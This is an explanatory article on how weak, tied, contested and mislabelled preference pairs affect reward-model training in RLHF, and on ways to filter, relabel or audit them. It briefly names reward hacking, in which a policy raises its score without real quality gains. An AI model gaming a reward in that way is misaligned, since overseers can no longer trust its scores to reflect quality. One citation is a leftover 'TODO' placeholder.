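# Filtering weak or ambiguous preference pairs before reward model training

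## How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives an AI system's response a single score, with a higher score predicting that people would like the response better. Developers train it on preference pairs, each of which consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the one an annotator preferred. Many of the labels mark close calls, are mistakes, or reflect real disagreement between people. Filtering weak or ambiguous pairs means deciding, before training starts, which pairs to drop, correct or give less weight. Developers next train a language model to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, so errors in the reward model can affect the language model's responses.

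Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the method, known as RLHF, into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then sample two or more responses to each of many prompts, ask people which they prefer, and fit the reward model to their judgements. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The KL penalty lowers the policy's reward the further it moves from a frozen copy of the starting model.

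RLHF is now one of several methods developers use to train a model after its initial training. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and describes it as the method for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify. In these areas, developers have no answer key they can use to find wrong labels.

### From a label to a gap between scores

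Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It makes the chance of preferring response A to response B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two responses to a prompt have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being preferred. The higher-scoring response has a probability of 0.73 if the gap is 1 and 0.95 if the gap is 3. Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding the same amount to every response's score for a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so a raw score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt.

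The reward model is normally a language model with its output layer swapped for one that returns a single number. Write "gap" for the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The loss on a pair, the quantity that training reduces, is then

loss = −log σ(gap)

and its gradient with respect to the model's parameters θ is

∇loss = −(1 − σ(gap)) × (∇r(chosen) − ∇r(rejected))

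Each training step raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected response's score. The update is weighted by 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen score minus the rejected score. This weight is the probability the model gives to the rejected response being preferred. It is 0.88 when the model scores the rejected response 2 points higher, 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.12 when the chosen response is 2 points ahead and 0.007 when it is 5 points ahead, and it never reaches zero. Zhao derives a gradient of the same form for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO replaces the scores with log-probabilities measured against the starting model.

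When two responses are about equally good, the gap between their scores should be near zero. But the label records only which response won, so a near tie enters the loss in the same form as a win everyone would agree on. At a gap of zero, training pushes the scores apart with half its maximum force, and it keeps pushing, more weakly as the gap grows, for as long as the pair stays in the data. The model therefore learns to reward whatever happens to distinguish the two responses, such as an extra sentence or a bulleted list.

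More labels on the same pair would have prevented this. Suppose ten annotators compare A and B, and six choose A. The total loss is −6 log σ(gap) − 4 log σ(−gap), where the gap is now A minus B. Its slope is 10σ(gap) − 6, which is zero when σ(gap) = 0.6, at a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. Beyond that point, widening the gap adds more loss on the four labels for B than it removes on the six for A. If the dataset holds only one of the ten labels, and that label favours A, the loss is 0.69 at a gap of zero, 0.51 at 0.405, 0.13 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. It keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimises it. Four times in ten, the single label favours B instead, and the loss keeps falling as the gap becomes more negative.

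*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how a case like this can affect the policy. Its example has three responses with true scores of 1, 0 and 0, and a dataset that compares the first with the second 1,000 times but the first with the third only once. That single comparison favours the first response with probability 0.73 and the third with probability 0.27. Either way, the best-fitting gap between their scores is infinite. If the comparison favours the third response, a policy trained hard to maximise the fitted scores settles on that response, even though its true score is 0.

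Zhu and colleagues' example is a lookup table, in which every response has its own score, whereas a real reward model shares its parameters across all pairs. If it trains on thousands of similar near-ties, each labelled once, with the labels split 60 to 40, and cannot memorise them one by one, the errors average out and the score gap should still land near 0.405. Zhu and colleagues also cite the classical result that, with a fixed pattern of comparisons and ever more data, the fitted scores converge to the true ones. A noisy label on a close call therefore does harm only when the model fits it individually, which is one reason developers usually make a single pass over the data. This precaution does not always prevent overconfidence. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) still names predicted probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry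 reward models.

### What an inflated gap does to the policy

The last step of RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_start)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. For a fixed prompt this problem has an exact solution. Zhao finds it by setting the derivative to zero under the constraint that the probabilities add up to one, which makes the logarithm of π/π_start equal to reward/β plus a constant. Hence

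π(response) = π_start(response) × exp(reward/β) / Z

with Z a normalising constant for the prompt. A large β keeps the policy close to where it began, and as β shrinks the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses. In practice nobody can list every possible response, so reinforcement learning only approximates this optimum.

For any two responses, Z cancels, and training multiplies the odds between them by exp(gap/β). Suppose β is 0.5 and the starting model is equally likely to write A or B. The gap of 0.405 that the ten annotators' labels supported multiplies the odds of A by 2.25, so the policy writes A in 69% of the cases where it writes one of the two. A gap of 2, which a single label could easily produce, multiplies the odds by about 55 and raises the share to 98%, although only six in ten annotators preferred A.

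### Near-ties, contested pairs and mislabelled pairs

A weak pair is one whose label could almost as easily have gone the other way, which can happen for two different reasons. One is a near-tie, in which every annotator finds the responses about equally good and picks one more or less at random. For example, a user might ask how to sleep better, and both responses might recommend a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a dark room, in a different order.

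A contested pair can arise when a user writes in a panic about a presentation the next day. Lambert gives two possible replies, a blunt one (practise a few times, get some sleep, stop overthinking) and a warm one that begins by acknowledging the stress. Some annotators will firmly prefer the first and others will just as firmly prefer the second. None of them are guessing, so asking more people would not settle the disagreement.

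A pair is mislabelled when the recorded label contradicts what the annotator would choose on careful reflection. For example, two models are asked who was president of the United States in 2006. The first answers in two sentences that it was George W. Bush. The second gives the name and then rambles about the governor of Florida and an international convention on plant varieties. An annotator who marks the second answer as better has probably pressed the wrong key. Such a pair is not necessarily weak, since ten out of ten annotators might well have preferred the first answer.

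The three call for different remedies. A near-tie has little to teach about which response is better, a contested pair records something true about the people who answered, and a mislabelled pair ought to have its label reversed. Unfortunately the loss does not separate them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the Bradley-Terry loss, taken over the whole distribution of comparisons, equals a constant plus a weighted average of

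KL(ω ‖ σ(gap))

where ω is the rate at which the first response wins and the weights reflect how often the data compare each pair. Nothing else about a pair enters. If ten annotators each choose A with probability 0.5, the rate is 0.5. If five choose A with probability 0.95 and five with probability 0.05, the rate is again 0.5. The best gap is zero in both cases, and so is the gradient there. With only one label per pair even the split disappears, and a near-tie, a contested pair, a slip and an obvious win all enter the loss as one plain win.

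Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-learning methods, report a result that pairwise preferences alone cannot identify the different types of annotator behind them, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. A cleverer loss on the same pairwise labels would therefore not distinguish these types. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the same obstacle for policies trained with DPO and points to feedback with a third option as a way around it. Forced choice is part of the problem, because an annotator with no "tie" button has to turn indifference into a preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether an observed split reflects lasting differences between people, hidden ties or a mixture. Asking the same person twice would help distinguish lasting differences from hidden ties, since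 people guessing at a near-tie will often contradict themselves and people with firm views mostly will not.

Some theory supports discarding every pair with a small gap, whatever the cause. Pukdee and colleagues show that a reward model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the gap is smaller than the gap itself, so close pairs are the easiest to misrank. In a simulation with 16 items, they spaced the true scores evenly without changing their order. Accuracy rose, most on the closest pairs, though the advantage shrank as the data grew. But that experiment changed the scores to be learned, whereas a filter only changes which comparisons the model gets.

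In a test on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on one of those datasets, UltraFeedback. The model trained on HH-RLHF had wider gaps on average than the one trained on SHP (10.8 against 8.8) but was less accurate (74.0% against 78.4%). They attribute this to coverage, because SHP's comparisons were more relevant to the distinctions that mattered in the test. A filter that widens the average gap by removing whole kinds of prompt could therefore make the reward model less accurate overall.

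### Three treatments in 2017

Doubtful comparisons have been a problem since the modern form of the method began. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players from human comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. They fitted their reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss and handled doubtful comparisons in three ways.

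When an annotator called two clips equally good, the researchers recorded a soft label, with a target of 0.5 for each clip instead of 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. The slope of the loss is then σ(gap) − 0.5, which is zero only when the scores are equal, so a tie pulls the scores together where a forced choice would have pushed them apart. The researchers considered these labels informative, and wrote that the ties in their simulated feedback still give the reward model a good deal of information "as long as they are not too common".

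Christiano and colleagues left a pair out of the database when the annotator could not compare the clips. The instructions told contractors to press "tie" for clips that looked about the same and "can't tell" for clips that were confusing or hard to evaluate. In the pendulum task, for instance, a pendulum that had fallen in both clips was a tie, and one that had swung off the edge of the screen was a "can't tell". This rule removed pairs that an annotator found too hard to judge, but the design had no way to handle pairs on which contractors firmly disagreed. The researchers do, however, mention inconsistency between contractors as a possible reason why human labels sometimes did worse than simulated ones on the Atari games.

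"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" assumes a 10% chance that the annotator answered at random on each label it keeps. The predicted probability becomes 0.9 × σ(gap) + 0.05, which can never exceed 0.95. The paper makes this adjustment because people make mistakes at a roughly constant rate, even when one clip is far better, whereas the plain Bradley-Terry model treats errors as vanishingly rare when the gap is wide. The adjustment reduces the influence of mistaken labels. When a label contradicts a gap of 5, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude of 0.99 under the plain loss and about 0.11 under the adjusted one.

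How much each treatment contributed is unknown. Christiano and colleagues say that early experiments favoured the 10% adjustment, but their published ablations vary other things, such as query selection and clip length. Later work on language models has often recorded less about each comparison. Lambert notes that even where annotators rate how much better one response is, the most common practice is to reduce the rating to chosen and rejected. According to *TODO* (2024), this means that a policy trained with DPO either learns an incorrect preference from tied responses or is trained without them.

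Someone preparing preference data today can choose among five treatments, once they have some estimate of how weak each pair is (from agreement between annotators, ratings of strength or a model's own scores):

- discard the weak pairs
- relabel them
- let preference strength shape the loss
- model the label noise explicitly, as the 10% assumption did in a simple way
- keep the disagreement as data in its own right

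Each treatment then has to pass three tests. The first is calibration, which means that the reward model's predicted probabilities match the rates at which people choose. The second is whether the treatment preserves the preferences of a minority. The third is whether it avoids reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without a matching gain in quality.

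## Measuring how weak a pair is, and why

Developers can estimate how weak a pair is from people's judgements or from models' scores. Asking annotators to rate the strength of each preference adds one click to each comparison. Collecting extra labels for each pair multiplies the cost of annotation, but it is the only way to estimate directly how often people choose each response. Reward models and general-purpose language models can score a finished dataset for the cost of computing, though their scores may differ from what people would choose.

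### Strength ratings

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public NVIDIA dataset for which three to five annotators rated each of about 40,000 pairs. The scale ran from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and had no zero, so an annotator who saw no difference still had to call one response slightly better, unless neither response was valid.

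A rating measures how large the difference looked to one person, on that person's own scale. One vendor's annotators rated the English and coding parts of the dataset, and put most pairs near −2 or 2. A second vendor handled the multilingual part, where ratings clustered around zero. The researchers suggest that the first vendor may train its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier. Until someone finds out which explanation is right, "slightly better" may not mean the same thing from both groups of annotators.

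The dataset's makers also filtered out some of the disagreement before they averaged the ratings. They kept only the three ratings per pair that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. Five ratings of 3, 3, 3, −3 and −3 would pass this filter as a unanimous 3, although two of the five annotators firmly preferred the other response. Averaging can also make disagreement look like indifference. When some annotators choose −1 and others 1, the average rounds to 0 even if each of them had a real, mild preference.

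In some datasets, annotators score each response separately, say from 1 to 5, instead of comparing responses directly. Developers then treat the difference between the scores as the strength of the preference. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found that preferences inferred from separate ratings are inconsistent with those from direct rankings. The score difference may therefore indicate the wrong preference on the close pairs that a filter is meant to catch.

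### Repeated labels

If several people label the same pair, the share who choose each response directly estimates the win rate. Few developers collect enough labels to do this well, and many do not report how often their annotators agree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (2026) cites a review that found no agreement statistics in the methodology sections of most of the major RLHF papers it covered.

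*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites modest rates of agreement, about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers and 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers. We can learn little about individual pairs from such averages. Two annotators would agree 63% of the time if each independently chose the better response 75.5% of the time on every pair (0.755² + 0.245² = 0.63), in which case no pair would be close to 50:50. They would also agree 63% of the time if 74% of the pairs were coin tosses and everyone agreed on the rest.

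Pinning down the rate for a single pair takes many labels. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, worked out how many a developer would need to get within 0.1 of the true rate p. Their figures match the standard formula

labels needed = z² × p(1 − p) / 0.1²

where z depends on how confident the developer wants to be (1.96 for 95% confidence). For p between 0.3 and 0.7, the answer runs from 28 labels per pair, at 75% confidence and p = 0.3 or 0.7, to 97 labels, at 95% confidence and p = 0.5. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, has about 160,000 pairs. At 97 labels each, it would need 15.5 million labels.

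With three to five labels per pair, agreement depends heavily on chance. If annotators choose by coin toss, three will agree unanimously a quarter of the time and five about 6% of the time, so a filter that keeps only unanimous pairs will keep some pairs with no real preference. It can just as easily drop pairs with a clear preference, since a 3 to 2 vote is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true preference rate anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.95.

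A split vote also doesn't distinguish near-ties from contested pairs unless annotators can record a tie. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use ties to separate the two, as part of a method for training policies with DPO. They object that existing methods treat a 3–2 vote like a 5–0 vote. Their method lets annotators vote A, B or tie, and estimates how often each annotator gives each vote when the true answer is A, B or a tie. Because the true answers are unknown, the method alternates between inferring the likely answers from the votes, giving more weight to reliable annotators, and re-estimating each annotator's reliability from those answers.

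Huang and colleagues measure agreement as 1 minus the entropy of the non-tie votes, with each vote weighted by its annotator's reliability. If the annotators are equally reliable, a 5–0 vote scores 1, a 4–1 vote scores 0.28 and a 3–2 vote scores 0.03. They leave ties out because a tie usually means the annotator was indifferent or unsure, not that they preferred the other response.

The method's weakness is that it assumes each pair has one true answer. Huang and colleagues describe that answer as a statistical summary and say they do not mean to force a single correct one. But someone who sincerely prefers short responses in a crowd that prefers long ones will repeatedly disagree with the inferred answer, and the method will rate that person as unreliable.

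### Scores from reward models trained on the same labels

A cheaper approach is to train a reward model on the whole dataset and then score the same pairs with it. Lin and colleagues measure a pair's strength by the absolute difference between its two responses' scores. To check this measure, they drew 512 pairs from HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 judge each one 12 times. Among the fifth of pairs with the largest differences, more than half got the same verdict all 12 times, and GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label on 83%. Among the fifth with the smallest differences, fewer than 40% got a unanimous verdict, and GPT-4 agreed with the label less than half the time.

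So the measure does track GPT-4's consistency with itself, although that is not the same as agreement between people. Lin and colleagues also take the absolute value of the gap, which discards the sign that separates pairs scored in favour of their label from pairs scored against it. A pair scored 5 points against its label therefore counts as just as strong as one scored 5 points in favour, even though it may well be mislabelled.

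Even a signed gap mixes two quantities. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, write the chance of preferring the first response as

σ((r₁ − r₂) / q)

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two responses and q measures how noisy people's choices are on that prompt. A reward difference of 0.4 with q = 1 and a difference of 2 with q = 5 both give a probability of 0.60. Comparisons alone can reveal only the ratio, so a small fitted gap may mean that the responses are about equally good, or that an unclear prompt made people choose erratically. Khorasani and colleagues train a small network to estimate q from the prompt, for use in DPO, but they warn that the estimate may reflect annotators' uncertainty, a hard task, a vague request or plain model error.

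In 2024, Wang and colleagues applied the idea to the whole HH-RLHF training set with ten reward models instead of one, each trained on the same pairs in a different random order. For each pair, they used the mean of the ten gaps to measure the strength of the preference and the standard deviation to measure how much the models differed. About 25% of pairs had a negative mean: on average, the models scored the rejected response higher, even though they had trained on labels that marked it as worse.

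Some examples show what the scores detect. When a user asked for a singer's home address, the chosen response refused and the rejected one agreed to give it, and the mean gap was 9.16. When another user wanted help with an outdoor running routine, both responses asked a question back (the chosen one was "What kind of running are you interested in?"), and the mean gap was 0.0027. A pair about how to study for a test had a mean gap of −5.86, which the researchers took as a sign that the label was wrong.

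They then scored the validation set in the same way, sorted it by mean gap, split it into groups of 500 pairs and compared the recorded labels with GPT-4's. Agreement was 0.956 in the highest-gap group, 0.544 for gaps near zero and 0.164 in the lowest-gap group, where GPT-4 usually preferred the response labeled as rejected.

The standard deviation across the ten models was lowest for pairs in the middle of the ranking, where all the models gave similar gaps close to zero, and rose towards both ends. A filter that looks for a high standard deviation would therefore miss most near-ties. It would also miss any bias that the training data gave to all ten models, because they differed only in the order of that data.

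Next, Wang and colleagues divided the training data into tenths by mean gap, trained a new reward model from scratch on each tenth, and tested all of them on the validation set:

- The two lowest tenths, where the mean gaps were negative, produced models that did worse than guessing.
- The next two, with gaps around zero, produced models that were right about half the time.
- The other six produced models that did much better than guessing, though the highest tenth was not the best of them.

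The training loss fell rapidly towards zero on the highest tenth of pairs, and the researchers concluded that the model had learned surface patterns that were enough to separate the responses in such obvious pairs. They sorted the data accordingly into incorrect, ambiguous and normal preferences.

### Why these scores are circular

Much of this pattern would appear even if every label in HH-RLHF were careful and sincere, so it doesn't show that a fifth of them were wrong. Suppose that 70% of annotators prefer longer answers and 30% prefer shorter ones, that each pair has one sincere label, and that the responses differ only in length. Reward models trained on all the pairs will learn to score longer answers higher, so the pairs labelled by the 30% will have negative gaps and rank last. A new model trained only on those pairs will learn to score shorter answers higher, and it will be right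 on 30% of a validation set labelled by the same group of annotators, which is worse than guessing.

The comparison with GPT-4 is better evidence because it adds a second judge. But it does not resolve the example, since a judge that also favours long answers would disagree with the 30% just as the reward models do.

Circularity can hide wrong labels as well as make correct ones look wrong. If a reward model fits a wrong label closely enough, the gap for that pair becomes positive and the pair looks sound. Developers can prevent this by scoring each pair with a model that was not trained on it. To estimate q, Khorasani and colleagues divide the prompts into five groups, train five policies with DPO on four groups each, and score every pair with the policy that was not trained on its prompt. A label then cannot influence its own score. The length example still comes out the same, because the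 held-out model has learned the majority's preference from other pairs.

### Public reward models and LLM judges

Using a reward model that someone else trained on other data can avoid this circularity. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used one public reward model to score five open DPO datasets. In four of them, the model scored the chosen response higher in only 70 to 80% of pairs. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that some of the original choices may have been arbitrary or made between nearly identical responses. The reward model may also have been wrong, and its scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

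Using several reward models reduces the influence of any one model's quirks. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) took eight high-ranking public reward models and counted how many agreed with each label in HH-RLHF. They argue that outside models are less likely than models trained on HH-RLHF to have learned its errors. Counting votes also avoids having to compare reward gaps across models, since a gap of 2 may be large for one model and small for another. However, it gives a tiny gap the same weight as a huge one.

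All eight models agreed with the label on 37% of pairs, four to seven agreed on another 37%, one to three on 19%, and none on 7%. The models disagreed with the label more often in the harmlessness part of the dataset, where all eight agreed with only 22% of labels, compared with 42% in the helpfulness part. Yeh and colleagues had people review a sample and found that many of the harmlessness pairs had two bad responses, a verdict that a reward model cannot represent.

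Unanimous disagreement with a label is the strongest evidence a committee of reward models can provide that the label is wrong, but it is weaker than the number of models suggests. If eight models each erred independently on a fifth of pairs, all eight would disagree with a correct label about three times in a million. Public reward models are often trained on the same popular datasets, so they probably all make the same mistake far more often than that.

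The choice of threshold also matters. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares two voting rules, which flag a label when all models disagree with it or when more than half do. It also tests a rule based on the reward gap, which treats a fixed share of pairs, between 10% and 40%, as incorrect. Under that rule, the developer sets the number of "incorrect" labels by choosing the share.

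The last measure is an LLM judge, a general-purpose language model prompted to evaluate the responses. Yeh and Li had GPT-4o score both responses in each pair and flagged the label if the rejected response scored higher. They randomised the order of the responses because judges tend to favour one position. Judges have other biases, and HelpSteer3 notes that GPT-4 is known to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to write like it.

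An LLM judge can help find near-ties, but it is poor at finding contested pairs, on which annotators disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested a widely used judging prompt on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair. The judge named a winner in 73.1% of pairs on which the annotators agreed, 42.6% of pairs that most of them called a tie, and 73.8% of pairs on which they disagreed. On a second dataset, the figures were closer together, at 64.6%, 51.9% and 57.3%. Selecting pairs with small reward gaps identified contested pairs no better than chance.

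When annotators disagreed about whether a model should have refused a request, the judge favoured the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. The judges in these studies are now old, and newer ones should make fewer factual mistakes. But greater accuracy will not resolve disagreements between people who want different things, and a judge that always picks a winner will still hide those disagreements.

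### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues also studied why annotators disagree, using two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, and its annotators could mark a tie, a slight preference or a significant one. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response on its own, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues used all the individual annotations, including those on pairs that HelpSteer2's makers had removed for high disagreement.

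*Diverging Preferences* calls a pair "diverging" when annotators disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs on which everyone recorded a tie or only a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of divergence. Three of the researchers then used the list to label 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

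| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request that allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, for example in a poem | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model lacks the ability | 4% | 4% |
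| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. Over 75% of the diverging pairs involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request. Even the last row mostly covers false statements and broken output in the responses, rather than careless labelling. One annotator may notice a problem that another misses, or they may disagree about how serious it is.

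The finding applies to firm disagreements, not to weak pairs in general, because the definition leaves out pairs with only slight preferences and so removes many near-ties. The researchers also inferred the causes from their own reading of the pairs. Because two responses nearly always differ in length, the researchers could easily attribute a disagreement to length even when someone had clicked the wrong button.

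Asking annotators for their reasons helps a little. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that 90.1% of annotators' written justifications mentioned factors close to the qualities the guidelines asked about, and only 5.9% mentioned style. But the guidelines told annotators to focus on substance, and people may give the reasons they think they should have.

Yeh and colleagues found many more mistakes because they looked at different pairs. They drew 40 pairs from each of their four vote groups and had three members of their own lab relabel them, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options. Among pairs where all eight reward models had objected and the new annotators also rejected the original label, they attributed 64% to mislabelling. Among pairs on which the new annotators disagreed with one another, mislabelling accounted for only 2%, subjective questions for 28%, different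 criteria for 29%, and different thresholds for the same criteria for 37%, as when one person finds a flaw serious and another does not.

These samples are small, but they fit with Zhang and colleagues' result. Many of the labels that outside models unanimously disagree with are mistakes, whereas annotators who disagree with each other mostly differ in taste. Estimates of how many weak pairs are "noise" therefore depend heavily on how the pairs were selected. Yeh and colleagues suggest sending a label back to the annotators when every reward model disagrees with it, and assigning extra annotators to pairs on which the models split.

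### An audit of 200 weak pairs

A developer can audit a sample to learn what a particular dataset contains. The procedure below combines the ideas above, and all its figures are invented.

Suppose a dataset has 12,000 pairs that held-out reward models mark as weak. In 9,000 of them the mean gap is close to zero, and in 3,000 it is clearly negative. The developer draws 120 pairs at random from the first group and 80 from the second. Each pair's original annotator and six new people from the same pool judge it twice, two weeks apart, with the order of the responses swapped the second time. They can choose "tie", and they explain each choice in one sentence. That makes 2,800 judgements, about as many as it would take to measure 29 pairs precisely at 97 labels each.

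Someone who picks the same response both times counts as firm. Anyone who switches or presses "tie" counts as wavering. The developer then sorts the pairs by these rules:

| Pattern among the seven people | Classification | Gap near zero (120) | Negative gap (80) | Total (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least four waver | Near-tie | 58 | 9 | 67 |
| At least two are firm on each side | Contested | 37 | 22 | 59 |
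| The original annotator firmly reverses the label, and at least five new people firmly agree with the reversal | Mislabelled | 5 | 29 | 34 |
| The original annotator firmly keeps the label, and at least five new people firmly prefer the other response | Lone dissent | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| At least five are firm for the recorded winner, and at most one is firm against | Clear win, wrongly flagged | 9 | 5 | 14 |
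| Anything else | Unresolved | 8 | 7 | 15 |

Without the "tie" button, a person who guesses will pick the same response twice half the time and appear to have a firm preference. If all seven annotators were guessing, the rule would identify the near-tie in only 50% of cases and would classify the pair as contested in about 25%. With the button, if people who see no difference press "tie" half the time and otherwise guess, the rule identifies more than 99% of near-ties. The two-week wait matters for a similar reason, because annotators who remember their first answer may repeat it just to be consistent.

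When nearly everyone else prefers the response an annotator rejected, asking that annotator again separates mislabelled pairs from lone dissents. The pair is mislabelled if the annotator agrees on reflection that the label was wrong, and a lone dissent if the annotator stands by the label, which then accurately records an unusual preference. Anyone auditing an old public dataset probably can't reach the original annotators and will have to count the two groups as one.

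In this example, a negative gap is a much better sign of a wrong label than a gap near zero, but only 29 of the 80 pairs with negative gaps are mislabelled. Reversing all 80 labels would correct those 29 and needlessly change the other 51. With only 80 pairs in the sample, the true share of mislabelled pairs in this group could be anywhere from about 26% to 47%, so a developer who needs a more precise estimate should sample more of them.

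The audit deliberately oversampled pairs with negative gaps, so the totals in the last column need adjusting before they describe the whole dataset. Mislabelled pairs make up 17% of the sample. Scaling each group to its real size gives 375 mislabelled pairs among the 9,000 with gaps near zero and about 1,088 among the 3,000 with negative gaps, which is roughly 12% of all weak pairs. By the same calculation, near-ties make up 39% and contested pairs 30%.

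Finally, the developer uses the written reasons to sort the contested pairs by cause, with a list like the one from Zhang and colleagues. Suppose the disagreement is about length or format in 31 of the 59 pairs, how to read an unclear request in 15, and whether to refuse in 13. Adding detail to the prompts about what the user wanted might resolve the disagreement in the 15, but it would do little to change the choice of someone who simply likes shorter answers.

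## Discarding or relabelling weak pairs

Once every pair has a score, a developer can delete the pairs that score below a cut-off or swap their chosen and rejected responses, which researchers call flipping the label. Neither treatment changes the loss function, and both take fairly little time and money. For the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, Yeh and Li estimate that a committee of six public reward models takes under six hours on four H200 graphics processors, and that GPT-4o costs about $350.

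### The procedure and its controls

A developer who wants to know whether a filter works can follow these steps:

1. Score every pair, preferably with models that did not train on it.
2. Choose a rule, such as "drop the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps" or "drop every pair whose label most of the committee disputes".
3. Apply the rule separately to each type of prompt, so that the mix of prompts stays the same.
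4. Train a new reward model from scratch on the remaining pairs.
5. Train two more for comparison, one on the full dataset and one on a random subset of the same size as the filtered one.
6. Test all three on pairs that played no part in choosing the cut-off.

A filter changes which pairs the model learns from and also reduces their number, which means fewer training steps if the developer makes a single pass over the data. A random subset of the same size gives the same number of steps, so a consistent difference in results between the filtered and random subsets must come from the choice of pairs. Repeating the random draw a few times shows how much the results vary by chance.

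### Filtering by size or by sign

A filter can use the size or the sign of the gap between a model's scores for the two responses. Filtering by size drops pairs whose responses score about the same, whichever one the annotator chose, while filtering by sign drops pairs in which the rejected response scores higher.

The difference affects what the new reward model learns. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 similar pairs, each with one label, and 70% of annotators prefer the more detailed response. A reward model that fits these labels well scores the more detailed response about 0.85 higher, which is ln(0.7/0.3). Depending on the cut-off, a size filter will either drop all 1,000 pairs or keep them all, with the labels still split 70 to 30.

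Suppose 700 of 1,000 labels favour the longer response and 300 favour the shorter one. A sign filter drops labels that disagree with an earlier reward model's ranking, so if that model prefers the longer response, the filter removes the 300. The remaining labels all agree, and the new model learns a mild preference as if it were unanimous. Flipping the 300 labels has the same effect but keeps all 1,000 pairs. Either change is right if the 300 labels were mistakes. If they were sincere, it erases a minority's preferences and makes the new model overconfident.

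### Keeping the pairs with the widest gaps

Lin and colleagues tested a size filter on HH-RLHF. They set aside 40,000 examples for reinforcement learning and trained an initial reward model on the rest. They then ranked the training pairs by absolute gap, kept the 40% to 90% with the largest gaps, and trained new reward models on those. The filtered sets had the same ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness pairs as the original data, and random subsets of equal size served as controls.

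Each reward model was then used to train a policy. GPT-4 compared each policy's responses to 512 test prompts with the responses annotators had originally chosen. The table gives each policy's win rate, with the share of training pairs kept in brackets. For the random and filtered subsets, it shows the best result across all shares tested.

| Starting model | Full data | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
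|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama-2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |

The filtered subsets beat the best random ones by 6 to 9 points. A win rate near 70% on 512 prompts has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain. With Mistral, a random 60% of the data beat the full dataset by 4.5 points. Random deletion cannot improve label quality, so differences of that size can evidently arise by chance.

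Lin and colleagues report the best trade-off from keeping 50 to 60% of the data. Win rates tended to fall when less was kept, which they attribute to the remaining pairs being so uniform that the reward model learned an oversimplified preference. The exception was OpenLLaMA, which did best at 40%, the smallest share they tried.

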